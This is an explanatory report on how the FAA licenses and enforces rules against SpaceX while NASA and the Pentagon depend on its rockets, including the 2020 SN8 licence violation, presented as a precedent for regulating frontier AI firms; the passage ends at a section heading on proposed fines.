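# SpaceX as Indispensable Supplier and Licensed Company: A Precedent for Frontier AI

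## How the US government buys and licenses rocket launches

Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 to build rockets and spacecraft, and the company now sells launches to private firms and governments. It has become an indispensable supplier, meaning one that the buyer cannot replace in the time its mission allows, to both the Defense Department and the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), which runs the US civil space programme. Another US government agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decides whether SpaceX may launch, and can fine the company or ground its rockets if SpaceX breaks the rules.

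SpaceX and its regulators clashed often enough between 2020 and 2026 to test whether a state can enforce rules against a company it cannot do without. The same question arises with frontier AI firms, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments now buy from these firms while still working out how to oversee them.

### Who buys and who licenses

NASA and the Defense Department sign launch contracts, set requirements for their own missions and face delays when a rocket can't fly, but they do not issue launch licences. A US company needs an FAA licence to launch or return a rocket commercially, and the FAA's Office of Commercial Space Transportation (AST) issues and enforces these licences. The power formally belongs to the Secretary of Transportation, who has delegated it to the head of the FAA, according to the FAA's *SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project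 at the Boca Chica Launch Site*. The FAA also leads the environmental study and consults environmental agencies, which keep their own powers under laws such as the Clean Water Act but cannot grant or refuse a launch licence.

Some government launches need no FAA licence. The U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, which contains the federal launch rules, exempts any launch that "the Government carries out for the Government". One clear example is NASA's Space Launch System, a Moon rocket that the agency owns and launches itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* notes that the agency in charge of such a mission also has authority over its safety, so the buyer is its own safety regulator.

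The rules differ when the government buys a ride on a private rocket. In 2015 Congress added that carrying a government astronaut does not by itself bring a flight under the exemption. A SpaceX flight that takes a NASA crew to the International Space Station therefore needs an FAA licence, even though NASA ordered and paid for it. The law is less clear about military satellites on private rockets, because it leaves open how much government control makes a launch the government's own. States may add launch rules stricter than the federal ones, provided that the two are consistent.

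The buyers also have a legal role in licensing. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must consult the Secretary of Defense on any licensing matter that affects national security, and the Secretary of Defense must identify the security interests at stake. But Congress barred the Defense Department from imposing requirements on a licensed company that duplicate the FAA's, unless the Secretary of the Air Force finds them necessary to protect the national security space programme. The Secretary of Defense or the NASA Administrator can displace a licensed launch from a government site for "imperative national need", but must make that decision personally and explain it to Congress within seven days.

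These arrangements make it normal for the Pentagon to call the licensing office, though they do not entitle a customer to ask for a lighter penalty on its supplier. An outsider will therefore struggle to tell whether a call is consultation or pressure.

### The dual mandate

AST works under the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984, which Congress has amended many times. The Act created what people in the field call a dual mandate, in which one agency has a legal duty both to promote commercial launch and to protect the public from it. The Secretary must use the licensing power in a way that keeps people and property safe and does not harm national security or foreign policy. The U.S. Code also requires the Secretary to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" private launches.

 

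The U.S. Code also lists economic growth and "simplifying and expediting" licences among the purposes of the Act.

A fair reading is that the FAA may promote the industry only within the limits of safety, so it cannot license a dangerous launch because the industry would benefit. But the text gives little guidance on how harshly to punish a breach that hurt nobody, and several of the SpaceX disputes involve such breaches. Promotion also has political support. Novelly (2026), in *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs*, reports that American launches made up 217 of the 329 commercial launches worldwide in 2025, and that President Trump has set a target of 1,000 federally supported launches a year by 2030.

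### What a licence review covers

The FAA reviews a license application in four areas. For public safety, it considers factors such as whether the rocket will fly over populated areas and what it carries. The current licensing rules, known as Part 450, limit expected casualties among the public to 0.0001 per launch, or one casualty in ten thousand launches (people in aircraft fall under a separate limit). The FAA also checks for conflicts with national security or foreign policy.

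The company must also insure against claims for injuries or property damage its rocket might cause. The government, which regulates the flight and may also be its customer, can pay part of any claims above the insured amount, under an arrangement that Congress has extended to September 2028.

The environmental review follows from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The FAA can write a shorter environmental assessment, which may end in a "finding of no significant impact", or a full environmental impact statement. NEPA does not require the agency to choose the least harmful option.

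The environmental part of the review may shrink. On 28 July 2026 the FAA proposed a rule that would let it waive requirements from 13 federal environmental laws, including NEPA and the Endangered Species Act, for certain launch licences. Jones (2026) reports in *FAA Space Waivers Face Environmental Test* that the rule was still a proposal in mid-August. Howell (2026) links it to a backlog in demand for space missions in *The US government wants to bypass environmental laws for commercial launches*. Jan Hasselman, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, told Novelly that the rule was part of a broader pattern of deregulation at a time when space needs more oversight.

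### The enforcement ladder

A licensed company must let federal inspectors into its launch sites, factories and test facilities. If they find a breach, the mildest formal sanction is a civil penalty, a fine the FAA can impose without going to a criminal court.

Congress set the maximum civil penalty at $100,000 per violation, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $262,666 by 2022 and $283,009 by 2023. The current maximum of $299,772 took effect on 30 December 2024 under the Department of Transportation's *Revisions to Civil Penalty Amounts, 2025* (2024). It did not increase for 2026 because a government shutdown had kept statisticians from producing the October 2025 price index that the formula requires, according to a memo from the White House budget director, Vought (2026), *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

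A new cap applies only to violations that happen after it takes effect. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Civil Penalty* (2024) therefore used the $283,009 cap for a June 2023 launch, even though the FAA sent the notice to SpaceX in September 2024. The FAA cited two regulations and proposed $350,000 in all.

Each day that a violation continues counts as a separate violation, but this adds little to the fine for a rocket launch, which is over in minutes. A flight on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket sells for tens of millions of dollars, so the maximum fine for one violation is well under one per cent of the price. Small fines are therefore poor evidence of a timid regulator, because Congress set the maximum low for everyone.

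The procedure leaves plenty of room to bargain. According to *Investigations, Enforcement, and Administrative Review* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, an FAA lawyer opens the case with a notice of the alleged facts, the rules at issue and a proposed penalty. The company has 30 days to pay, send in evidence, ask for a lower figure or request an informal meeting. If the two sides do not settle, the lawyer sends a final notice, and the company has 15 days to ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. An appeal from the judge's decision goes to the FAA Administrator or the head of AST, or someone acting for them, so the head of the office charged with promoting the industry can make the agency's final decision. After that, the company can go to court.

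At any point the FAA lawyer may instead agree to a compromise order. The company pays, the FAA makes no finding of a violation, and nobody may use the order as evidence of a prior violation in a later penalty or licensing case. A company could settle several cases this way and still have no formal record of violations at its next licence review.

Suspension and revocation are much heavier penalties. Under the eCFR's *Compliance and Enforcement*, the FAA may suspend or revoke a licence if the company has "substantially failed to comply" with the law or its licence, or if public safety, property, national security or foreign policy requires it. The decision normally takes effect at once and stays in force while the company contests it. For a company that launches every few days, even a short suspension would cost far more than the largest fine. It would also delay the government's own missions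 on the same rocket, so the government's dependence on the company could become a problem.

The FAA's strongest enforcement power is the emergency order, which lets the head of AST immediately stop a launch, a reentry or the operation of a whole site. Congress required only a decision that the activity is detrimental to safety, property or a national interest. The FAA's regulation also requires that the agency's other powers could not deal with the harm effectively, which is a slightly stricter test than Congress set.

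A rocket can also be grounded without anyone accusing the company of a violation. After a launch failure, the rules require a mishap investigation, which the company normally runs itself under FAA supervision. The FAA's *Compliance, Enforcement & Mishap* lists nine kinds of mishap, including a serious injury, hazardous debris outside the planned area and failure to complete the flight. The company must send the FAA a preliminary written report within five days.

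The company can fly again once it has finished the investigation, the FAA has accepted its final report and it has made the corrections. It can also ask to return to flight while the investigation is still open. To return early, it must show that it has measures in place to prevent a repeat, and that the mishap either did not endanger the public or posed a danger it has since reduced enough. Early return makes sense when the failure was harmless and well understood, but the FAA has to judge the risk before all the evidence is in, when waiting customers are most impatient.

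### Softened enforcement

Most of these powers are discretionary. The FAA can choose whether to suspend a licence, stop a launch, or reduce or drop a fine. Officials can usually go easy on a company without breaking a rule, so their reasons for doing so are important.

Softened enforcement here means that a regulator enforces its rules less than they allow, for reasons other than safety. For example, the FAA would be softening enforcement if it dropped a fine because NASA needed the rocket next month. Dropping the same fine because the breach endangered nobody would be ordinary judgement.

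A regulator can be lenient in three ways. The most visible is to find a breach in a particular case and impose only a small fine, give a warning or do nothing. Another is permissive licensing, in which the regulator approves a launch or a licence change that a stricter reading of the same rules would have delayed or refused. This is harder to see because the company commits no violation, so a count of fines will miss it. The regulator can also weaken a rule, which changes what counts as a violation for every company.

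Weaker rules are also the hardest to judge, because old rules can be bad. In October 2026 the Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions to Accelerate Commercial* proposed combining three required safety analyses into one submission and dropping duplicate analyses. The department says safety standards would stay the same. If so, the changes are overdue housekeeping. They would be softened enforcement only if they reduced public protection for the sake of speed.

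The same five questions help with every dispute between SpaceX and a regulator:

1. What did the rule require?
2. What did the company do?
3. What could the regulator have done about it?
4. What did the regulator do?
5. Did a government customer intervene?

The regulator did less than it could have, and this needs explaining. A record of NASA or the Pentagon intervening would be fairly direct evidence that the government's dependence on SpaceX was the reason. The lack of such a record is weaker evidence against that explanation, since officials who already know that NASA needs a rocket could hold back without being asked.

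There are several possible explanations for the regulator's restraint. It may have held back because the government depended on SpaceX's rockets. The dual mandate could also produce the same leniency towards any launch company, including one the government did not depend on. AST may simply have lacked the staff to inspect and litigate, and the hiring push described in the Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* (November 2026) is at least consistent with that explanation. Officials may have been influenced more by Musk's standing with the president than by his rockets. Or the FAA may have soundly judged that the breach posed little risk to the public and responded in proportion.

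## How NASA and the Pentagon came to depend on SpaceX

### Cargo flights and fixed prices

In 2006 NASA was preparing to retire the Space Shuttle and needed another way to get supplies to the International Space Station, so it offered private companies money towards developing one. SpaceX had launched only one rocket, which failed within a minute, but that August it won $278 million, which NASA later increased to $396 million. NASA paid in instalments, each after SpaceX passed an agreed milestone such as a design review or a test flight, and SpaceX had to raise the rest itself. The other winner, Rocketplane Kistler, could not raise its share, so NASA dropped it in 2007 and brought in Orbital Sciences instead.

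NASA ordered the actual deliveries in December 2008, under a $1.6 billion contract for 12 flights. SpaceX was nearly out of money at the time. It had first reached orbit three months earlier, with a small rocket called Falcon 1, and the much larger Falcon 9 that was to carry the cargo had never flown. NASA had become SpaceX's anchor customer, a buyer whose early, large and steady orders let a company build a new capability.

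NASA fixed the price of these deals in advance. For most earlier spacecraft, it had signed cost-plus contracts, in which NASA reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee, so taxpayers pay for any overrun. With a fixed price, the company pays for any overrun and keeps whatever it saves. SpaceX still sells most of its launches this way. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its 2026 share offering, warns investors that the company must absorb extra costs even when it did not cause them.

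The bargain worked well for both sides on the Falcon 9. NASA estimated in 2011 that developing the rocket with its traditional methods would have cost about $4 billion, while SpaceX had spent roughly $300 million. By 2017 the company was routinely landing and reusing the rocket's first stage, and it could sell the same rocket to anyone. The average cost of putting a kilogram into low orbit fell from $15,000 in the early 2000s to $4,000 by 2025, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *SpaceX’s hold over orbit matches East India Company’s grip on maritime trade* (2026).

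But NASA had bought a service and did not own the rocket, the factory or the designs, so SpaceX kept the capability NASA had helped pay for.

### Crew flights and Boeing's Starliner

After the last Shuttle flight in 2011, NASA had to buy seats for its astronauts on Russia's Soyuz capsule. To end that dependence, it hired two American companies in September 2014 to fly its astronauts at fixed prices. Boeing received up to $4.2 billion for a capsule called Starliner, and SpaceX up to $2.6 billion for a crew version of its Dragon cargo capsule. Hiring both gave NASA a second source, meaning another supplier able to do the same job. Boeing looked like the safer choice because it had decades of experience in human spaceflight.

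SpaceX flew its first NASA crew in May 2020. Boeing's Starliner had failed to reach the space station on an uncrewed test five months earlier, and it did not carry astronauts until June 2024. Several of its thrusters then failed as it approached the station. NASA sent the capsule home empty, and its two astronauts, who had expected to stay about a week, returned in a SpaceX Dragon after nine months. In November 2025 NASA cut Boeing's order from six flights to four and decided that the next one would carry only cargo.

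The fixed price protected NASA's budget, since Boeing absorbed more than $2 billion in losses. It also left Boeing with little reason to keep spending on a capsule that loses money. Starliner is also constrained by its rocket, the Atlas V. Smith reports in *Vulcan’s Return-to-Flight Fails* (2026) that only six remain, all reserved for Boeing. NASA did what a careful buyer should do and still ended up relying on one American capsule to take crews to the station.

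### The lunar lander

NASA initially chose a single supplier for its Moon lander. In April 2021 it awarded SpaceX $2.9 billion to land astronauts on the Moon with a version of Starship, the very large reusable rocket the company was developing. NASA had hoped to choose two companies, but Congress had given it much less money than it requested. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, had bid about twice as much as SpaceX. It challenged the award before the government's auditors and then in court, and lost both times.

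NASA bought a second landing from SpaceX in 2022 for $1.15 billion. In May 2023 it gave Blue Origin $3.4 billion to develop a lander called Blue Moon. NASA got its second supplier two years late and at a higher price than it was paying SpaceX.

### Military launches

The Pentagon began to rely on SpaceX later than NASA did, and less willingly. Its established launch supplier was United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture that Boeing and Lockheed Martin formed in 2006. ULA had almost no competition to launch large military satellites until SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 for the right to bid. The Air Force certified the Falcon 9 the following year.

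In August 2020 the Pentagon chose SpaceX and ULA for its next round of launches and gave ULA about 60 per cent of the work. *SpaceX and ULA win massive national security launch contracts* (Strout, 2020) put the plan at more than 30 heavy-lift launches between fiscal years 2022 and 2027. ULA intended to fly its share on a new rocket, Vulcan, which did not launch until January 2024. The Space Force, the military branch that buys these launches, then began moving satellites to SpaceX's Falcon 9, which was ready. Spaceflight Now (2026) reports that one GPS navigation satellite planned for a Vulcan flew on a Falcon 9 instead, and that a second followed the same accelerated model.

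By the next big award, in April 2025, SpaceX had overtaken ULA. The Space Force divided 54 missions worth $13.7 billion among three companies. SpaceX got 28 missions, ULA 19 and Blue Origin seven, according to Aeronaut.media. SpaceX's share was worth about $5.9 billion, ULA's $5.4 billion and Blue Origin's $2.4 billion, or roughly $210 million a launch for SpaceX, $280 million for ULA and $340 million for Blue Origin. The missions differ in difficulty, so these averages are only a rough guide to prices, but they suggest that the Pentagon was paying extra to keep other suppliers in business.

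SpaceX received an even larger share of the first assignments under this award. In October 2025 the Space Force gave SpaceX five launches and ULA two, according to AIAA's *Space Force Announces SpaceX, ULA Assigned to First Set of Key Launches* (2025). Blue Origin got none because its New Glenn rocket was not yet certified.

The Pentagon buys less demanding launches separately, through a programme that SpaceNews values at $5.6 billion over five years. Companies compete for each order. SpaceX won an early batch of nine launches. It later won nine more for $739 million, according to Defense Daily's *SpaceX Wins String Of Launches For NSSL Phase 3, Lane 1*. Both batches carry satellites for the Space Development Agency, which is building a military network in low orbit, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites.

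### Starshield

The government also buys satellites from SpaceX. Starshield is a military and intelligence version of Starlink, the company's satellite internet network. The National Reconnaissance Office reportedly signed a $1.8 billion contract for a Starshield network in 2021. In May 2026 the Space Force placed two larger orders within four days. The first was $2.29 billion for the backbone of a military data network, with a working prototype due by the end of 2027. The second was $4.16 billion for satellites that track moving aircraft.

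Nick David argues in the trade publication SatNews (2026) that these awards ended the Pentagon's attempt to spread its space work across many companies. The Space Development Agency, set up in 2019, was supposed to stop any one contractor from owning the military's low-orbit network. It bought small satellites from competing firms every two years. But in its 2027 budget, the Space Force did not fund the agency's next batch of communications satellites and moved their job to the new data network. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman still have $1.1 billion and $764 million of work on missile-tracking satellites, but those satellites will depend on a SpaceX network to relay their data.

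The Space Force has responded that SpaceX will not be the only supplier, that other firms can compete for later aircraft-tracking orders and that the data network will be open to several companies. David doubts this openness will help if no second company is under contract to build a compatible backbone before SpaceX's prototype starts work. His concern about timing is reasonable, because an open standard prevents dependence on one supplier only if another company can build to it, and SpaceX will have a head start in testing, operating experience and the equipment that other contractors must connect to. Still, the prototype was unfinished in late 2026, and the Space Force could still fund a rival.

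A buyer can move a satellite from one rocket to another with some delay and expense, but replacing a communications network once weapons and sensors rely on it would be much harder.

### Who else could do the work in late 2026

Estimates of SpaceX's market share depend on what one counts. The Bennett School puts it at 94 per cent of US launches in 2025, while Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Space Force Scrambles as SpaceX Retires Its Major Rocket* (2026), puts it at 85 per cent. Much of the gap probably comes from Rocket Lab, an American company that launches mainly from New Zealand. TechSpot's *SpaceX has stopped taking Falcon 9 bookings past 2028* (2026) reports 165 Falcon 9 flights that year, which is about half of all commercial launches worldwide. By weight, SpaceX carried around 75 per cent of everything sent into space.

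Most of those flights carried the company's own Starlink satellites, so the government's own missions are a better guide than market share to how much it needs SpaceX. SpaceX tells investors that in 2025 it launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the national security programme, and all five US crew and cargo missions to the space station.

One of those five was a Cygnus, the cargo craft built by NASA's other supplier, now part of Northrop Grumman. Northrop Grumman's own rocket had relied on a Ukrainian-built first stage and Russian engines, and the war in Ukraine cut off the supply. So although NASA had two cargo craft, both flew on Falcon 9s that year.

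ULA should be the Pentagon's main alternative, but its Vulcan rocket has had a poor start. According to Smith, only the first and third of its five flights went to plan. A nozzle on a solid rocket booster malfunctioned on the second flight and on the fourth, in February 2026, although the payloads reached orbit both times. The Space Force then stopped using Vulcan for national security missions. Vulcan had been due to fly seven of them in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Reassigns GPS III Launch to SpaceX's Falcon 9*.

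The Space Force moved another GPS satellite to SpaceX while the investigation continued, as it announced in Space Systems Command's *USSF prioritizes GPS III capability delivery timeline*. It reassigned six more launches in October, according to SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026). In partial exchange, the Space Force plans to give ULA some of SpaceX's later missions, which adds to ULA's future business but doesn't help launch satellites that have to fly this year.

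Vulcan's return to flight on 15 November 2026 ended in ULA's first total failure and the loss of 40 Amazon internet satellites. Novelly (2026) reports in *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"* that ULA's early findings pointed to too little fuel reaching the engines. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told him that Vulcan might take a long time to regain certification to launch sensitive military satellites.

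Blue Origin is in a similar position. In May 2026, a New Glenn exploded during an engine test on the rocket's only launch pad. Blue Origin hopes to fly again in January 2027, and New Glenn must then complete its certification flights before it can carry the most important military satellites.

The Space Force has been letting newer companies compete for orders, including Impulse Space and Relativity Federal (Novelly, 2026, *Space Force adds two startups to military’s growing list*). But a company that is allowed to bid may still be far from having a working rocket. According to the market research firm Quilty Space, established rocket makers typically missed the target date for a new rocket's first launch by two to four years, and new providers average fewer than three launches a year in their first five years.

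NASA and the Pentagon cannot readily switch to foreign rockets either. The National Space Transportation Policy that Trump issued in August 2026 requires government payloads to fly on American-made vehicles, with some exceptions (Inman, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Space Dominance*).

### SpaceX is retiring the rocket the government needs

The government depends most on the Falcon 9, which SpaceX wants to replace with Starship. The company has made no formal announcement, but *Coming to terms with the end of the Falcon 9* (Foust, 2026) reports that satellite executives said privately in September 2026 that a Falcon 9 was now effectively impossible to buy for any commercial mission. SpaceX also plans to phase out Dragon, according to a Spaceflight Now report relayed in Slashdot's *As 'Falcon Heavy' Launches, SpaceX Plans Dragon and Falcon 9 Phase Out* (2026).

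Starship was not ready to take over. By late October it had launched 14 times and put payloads into orbit once (Dominik, 2026, *A New Era for Space Launch?*). Many military satellites are also not designed to fit it.

The change has already affected military orders. InternetUA's *SpaceX може залишити Пентагон без ракет для запуску супутників* (2026), citing Politico, reports that SpaceX declined all three future missions for which the Space Force recently sought launches, and that no other company offered a rocket. Two of the missions were for the Space Development Agency. The Space Force says it uses several providers so that no single rocket's retirement harms national security, and it expects them to fly its missions in the coming months. But Quilty expects the worst shortage in 2028, when it may be hard to find rockets for 44 medium and heavy missions, and it made that forecast before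 Vulcan failed in November.

SpaceX had warned investors in its prospectus that it might put its own payloads ahead of additional government contracts, partly because of the cost of complying with procurement rules and partly to pursue its plans for computing in orbit. It added that doing so could "impact our relationship with regulators". The warning is notable because regulators are not supposed to care whether a licensed company accepts government work. SpaceX may only be listing every conceivable risk, as prospectuses do, but its lawyers evidently thought the government might not keep its roles as customer and regulator separate.

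### How much SpaceX depends on the government

SpaceX needs the government much less than it did in 2008. It attributes about one-fifth of its 2025 revenue to federal agencies. *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (Phillips, 2026) gives the share as 20.9 per cent. Total revenue was about $18.7 billion, so the government paid SpaceX roughly $3.9 billion.

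The federal share is somewhat understated because SpaceX's total revenue includes Musk's AI company and the social network X, which joined SpaceX only in February 2026 (Washington Technology, *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions*, 2026). SpaceX reports $3.2 billion of 2025 revenue for its AI business. If hardly any of that came from the government, the federal share of the rest was about a quarter.

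SpaceX would probably survive losing a quarter of its space and internet revenue, though the loss would hurt. Its connectivity business, mainly Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion on revenue of $11.4 billion in 2025. Starlink's customers include government agencies, but much of its revenue comes from households and businesses. NASA and the Pentagon, by contrast, would need years to replace SpaceX's launches, however much they spent.

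The contracts give some power to the government, which can end or shrink most of them for its own convenience. SpaceX lists this among the risks to its business, and also warns that a change of party in the White House or Congress could make procurement and regulation less favourable to it.

However, the government has more power over SpaceX as a regulator and landlord than as a customer. Starlink needs a steady supply of new satellites, and SpaceX can't launch them from the United States without an FAA licence. It also needs permission to use radio frequencies, and it launches many of its rockets from federal land in Florida and California. The agencies that buy from SpaceX have little leverage over it, which gives them a reason to want regulators to be lenient, even though a strict regulator could restrict the company's operations.

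### The June 2025 dispute

Trump and Musk tested this mutual dependence in June 2025. Musk had led the administration's effort to cut federal spending in the first months of the year, then turned against Trump's main budget bill. On 5 June Trump wrote that cancelling Musk's government contracts and subsidies would be the easiest way to save billions of dollars. Musk replied the same day that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon immediately. He withdrew the threat within hours, after a stranger on X advised him to cool off for a couple of days.

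If Musk had carried out his threat, the United States would have depended on Russia to get astronauts to the station and back. *US Space Strategy Can't Rely on SpaceX Alone* (Gargiulo 2025) calls the threat idle. SpaceX would have broken its agreements with NASA and lost the revenue, and no future customer could have trusted it with an important mission. The government also has legal means to resist such a move, such as the Defense Production Act, which lets a president require companies to put national defence orders first. But a court victory or a presidential order would not have helped NASA much if the engineers who run Dragon had stopped work.

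After Trump posted his threat, officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that they could not cancel most of them because the work was too critical to national security. Gargiulo, who puts the value of the company's government contracts at roughly $22 billion, takes this as proof that "we need Elon Musk more than he needs us". Her article is an opinion piece, and the account of the review comes from press reports because the administration did not publish its findings. The result is still persuasive, because the officials had a strong political reason to find something to cut. The timing was also fairly good for the government, since the Space Force had certified Vulcan three months earlier and New Glenn had reached orbit on its first flight. Officials conducting a similar review in late 2026 would have found fewer alternatives.

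Gargiulo's conclusion goes too far in one respect. The review covered existing contracts, which are the hardest to cancel because satellites and crews are already waiting for those flights. A customer can more easily choose another supplier for its next order, especially if a rival is almost ready.

### NASA reopens the lander contract

NASA used that freedom four months later. On 20 October 2025 its acting head, Sean Duffy, said that SpaceX was behind schedule with the lunar lander and that he would open the contract to competitors such as Blue Origin. SpaceX's prospectus shows that by the spring of 2026 Starship had still not attempted the in-orbit refuelling that a Moon landing requires. Duffy was also Secretary of Transportation, so for several months he led both one of SpaceX's largest customers and the department that licenses its launches.

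Musk responded by insulting Duffy online. SpaceX more usefully told NASA that it was working on a simpler plan that could return astronauts to the Moon sooner. The company also defended its record, saying that it had completed dozens of contract milestones and was paying for most of Starship's development itself. This was fair, because a fixed-price supplier that runs late also spends its own money. But NASA had put pressure on SpaceX without cancelling anything, and it got a new proposal within days.

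Duffy could name a plausible replacement because NASA had been paying Blue Origin to build Blue Moon since 2023, whereas in June no company could plausibly have replaced Dragon.

SpaceX kept the contract, but Werner (2026) reports in *SpaceX Is So Confident In Its New Starship Rocket* that the company must have Starship operational by 2028 to hold on to the work. NASA has since become less able to enforce that deadline. Blue Moon is supposed to fly on New Glenn, and after the May 2026 explosion David judged that Blue Moon had lost any realistic chance of taking part in Artemis III, the next mission in NASA's Moon programme.

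## Launch licence violations and fines, 2020 to 2025

### The flight of Starship SN8

SpaceX flew the first high-altitude test of Starship from Boca Chica, Texas, on 9 December 2020, although the FAA had refused the permission that the flight needed. The prototype, called SN8, was an early version of the rocket's upper stage. It flew for nearly seven minutes, came down too fast because of low pressure in a fuel tank, and exploded on landing. The explosion hurt nobody, and SpaceX considered the test a success.

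The refusal concerned the harm an explosion could do far from the launch pad, a danger the FAA calls "far field blast overpressure". An exploding rocket sends out a shock wave that usually weakens quickly with distance. But wind and layers of warm air can bend the wave back towards the ground and concentrate it on a place miles away, where it can break windows and injure people with flying glass. Whether a rocket is safe to launch therefore depends partly on the weather that day.

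The FAA had approved an attempt the day before, but SpaceX called it off because of an engine problem. On the day of the flight, the FAA rejected SpaceX's weather and launch modelling because a shock wave might endanger people living nearby. This account comes from FOX Business' *SpaceX ignored multiple FAA warnings about December Starship launch*, which drew on confidential documents obtained by the technology news site The Verge. SpaceX had asked for a waiver to "exceed the maximum public risk allowed by federal safety regulations", in the FAA's words, and the FAA had refused.

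SpaceNews reports that the rules capped the risk to any one person at one in a million, in addition to the usual limit on expected casualties. A flight can exceed both limits and still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, so the harmless outcome does not show that the FAA was wrong to refuse.

An FAA inspector at the site warned SpaceX throughout the launch process that it risked breaking its licence. Gizmodo (2021) reports that some warnings came minutes before liftoff. SpaceX staff went ahead because they "assumed that the inspector did not have the latest information", according to the documents.

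SpaceX later defended its decision by criticising the FAA's software, which it called a "source of frustration" and "inaccurate at times or overly conservative". This could be a fair complaint, because a model that overstates the danger makes a company lose launch days without improving safety. But SpaceX had asked for a waiver, so it knew that the flight exceeded the limit according to the FAA's figures. A licensed company can dispute those figures before a launch, but it can't use its own figures instead on launch day.

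The FAA did not trust SpaceX's figures either. Wayne Monteith, then head of AST, wrote to SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, that the company had used methods that "appeared to be hastily developed to meet a launch window". He also described "a concerning lack of operational control and process discipline" in the letter, which Tangermann quotes in *SpaceX Ignored FAA Warnings Before Massive Starship Explosion*. Anonymous sources told The Verge that FAA investigators could not determine whether SpaceX had broken its licence on purpose. It is also unclear whether Musk had any part in the decision to launch.

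### How the FAA closed the case

The FAA stopped all testing at Boca Chica that could affect public safety and told SpaceX to investigate what had gone wrong, including its safety culture and decision-making. The FAA later described this as a seven-week pause. SpaceX had hoped to fly the next prototype, SN9, on 28 January 2021. The FAA approved the company's changes late on 1 February, and SN9 flew the next day. The pause delayed the flight by only about five days against SpaceX's own target, probably because the company needed much of the seven weeks to get SN9 ready anyway.

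Even that delay angered Musk. He wrote that the FAA's space division had "a fundamentally broken regulatory structure", with rules meant for a handful of disposable rockets a year flying from a few government sites. He was right that the rules were old, and the FAA was already replacing many of them with Part 450. But Part 450 kept the same limit on expected casualties, so the SN8 flight would still have been illegal under the new rules.

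The FAA then announced that it expected to take "no further enforcement action". It explained that its enforcement is meant to change a company's behaviour, and SpaceX had now changed its procedures.

Jared Zambrano-Stout, a former AST official who had become a lobbyist, thought this was a mistake. He told SpaceNews that a company that breaks its licence has taken "a calculated risk with your life and property", and warned that the FAA would lose credibility with Congress if it did not enforce its licences. Levin and Bachman (2021) report in *SpaceX lacked FAA approval for launch that ended in fireball* that he also argued that penalties show other companies that breaking a licence has consequences. This argument is stronger than the FAA's explanation, which covers only SpaceX's future conduct, because a fine also warns other companies that might be tempted to launch in breach of their licences.

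The FAA tightened SpaceX's licence so that, from 12 March 2021, Starship test flights required an FAA safety inspector at Boca Chica. SpaceNews reports that SpaceX had to cancel a launch on 29 March because the inspector could not get there in time. The condition gave SpaceX a good reason to cooperate, since it could not legally fly without the inspector. However, an inspector had also been on site for SN8, and SpaceX had launched despite the warnings, so an inspector's presence did not guarantee that SpaceX would heed the FAA.

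On the day the new condition took effect, the FAA Administrator, Steve Dickson, told Musk by phone that he expected a safety culture that "strictly follows FAA rules". He was gentler in a public speech on 23 March, when he said that the six commercial launch mishaps since October had all been "successful failures", meaning that they were consistent with an FAA analysis showing that the public would be safe. SN8 was one of the six, but it did not fit his definition because the FAA's analysis had found that the risk to the public was too high.

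### The inquiry in Congress

FOX Business' *House panel probes SpaceX launch activities* reports that staff of the House Transportation Committee spent two months examining SpaceX's launches, which they thought raised "serious questions". On 25 March 2021 the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, and the head of its aviation subcommittee, Rick Larsen, wrote to Dickson that they were disappointed the FAA had let SpaceX investigate itself and had imposed no penalty. They asked for a strict policy on licence violations that included fines, and urged the FAA to "resist any potential undue influence on launch safety decision-making", without saying whose influence they feared.

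Monteith defended the outcome at a hearing in June, saying he would not have let SpaceX fly again unless he was confident it had fixed its procedures and safety culture. Tory Bruno, then head of SpaceX's rival ULA, told the committee that companies that break their licences should face "enforcement and impactful consequences". Bruno had a commercial interest in saying so. SpaceX was not at the hearing, and an industry source told SpaceNews that the committee had not invited it.

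DeFazio blamed the dual mandate and promised a bill to end it. He argued that NASA or the Commerce Department could promote the industry and leave the FAA to regulate it. Monteith replied that safety came first in everything his office did, and that its duty to promote launches did not include activities such as marketing. An official from Congress's audit office told the committee that the government had last reviewed the dual mandate in 2008 and that another review might be worthwhile. DeFazio's committee had little power to act because the House Science Committee has jurisdiction over AST, and the dual mandate is still law.

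The FAA was lenient over SN8, since it had grounds for a fine and chose not to seek one. The government's dependence on SpaceX does not obviously explain this. NASA did not choose Starship as its lunar lander until April 2021, more than two months after the FAA closed the case. NASA already relied on the Falcon 9 and Dragon, but those flew under other licences, and a fine over SN8 would not have grounded them. There is also no public record of NASA or the Pentagon speaking up for SpaceX. The FAA may still have been reluctant to punish a company so important to the government, but the simpler explanation is that it preferred to get the problems fixed rather than punish the company.

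### The fine over collision data

The FAA did fine SpaceX for its next publicly known violation, which was much less dangerous. At least seven days before each launch attempt, a company must send the FAA the rocket's planned path so that the agency can calculate the chance of it hitting one of the thousands of tracked objects in orbit. In February 2023 the FAA (2023) proposed a $175,000 penalty because SpaceX had not submitted this data directly to the agency before launching Starlink satellites on 19 August 2022.

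SpaceX paid. The penalty was about two-thirds of the maximum for a single violation in 2022, so the FAA was not being especially lenient.

### The $633,009 in proposed fines

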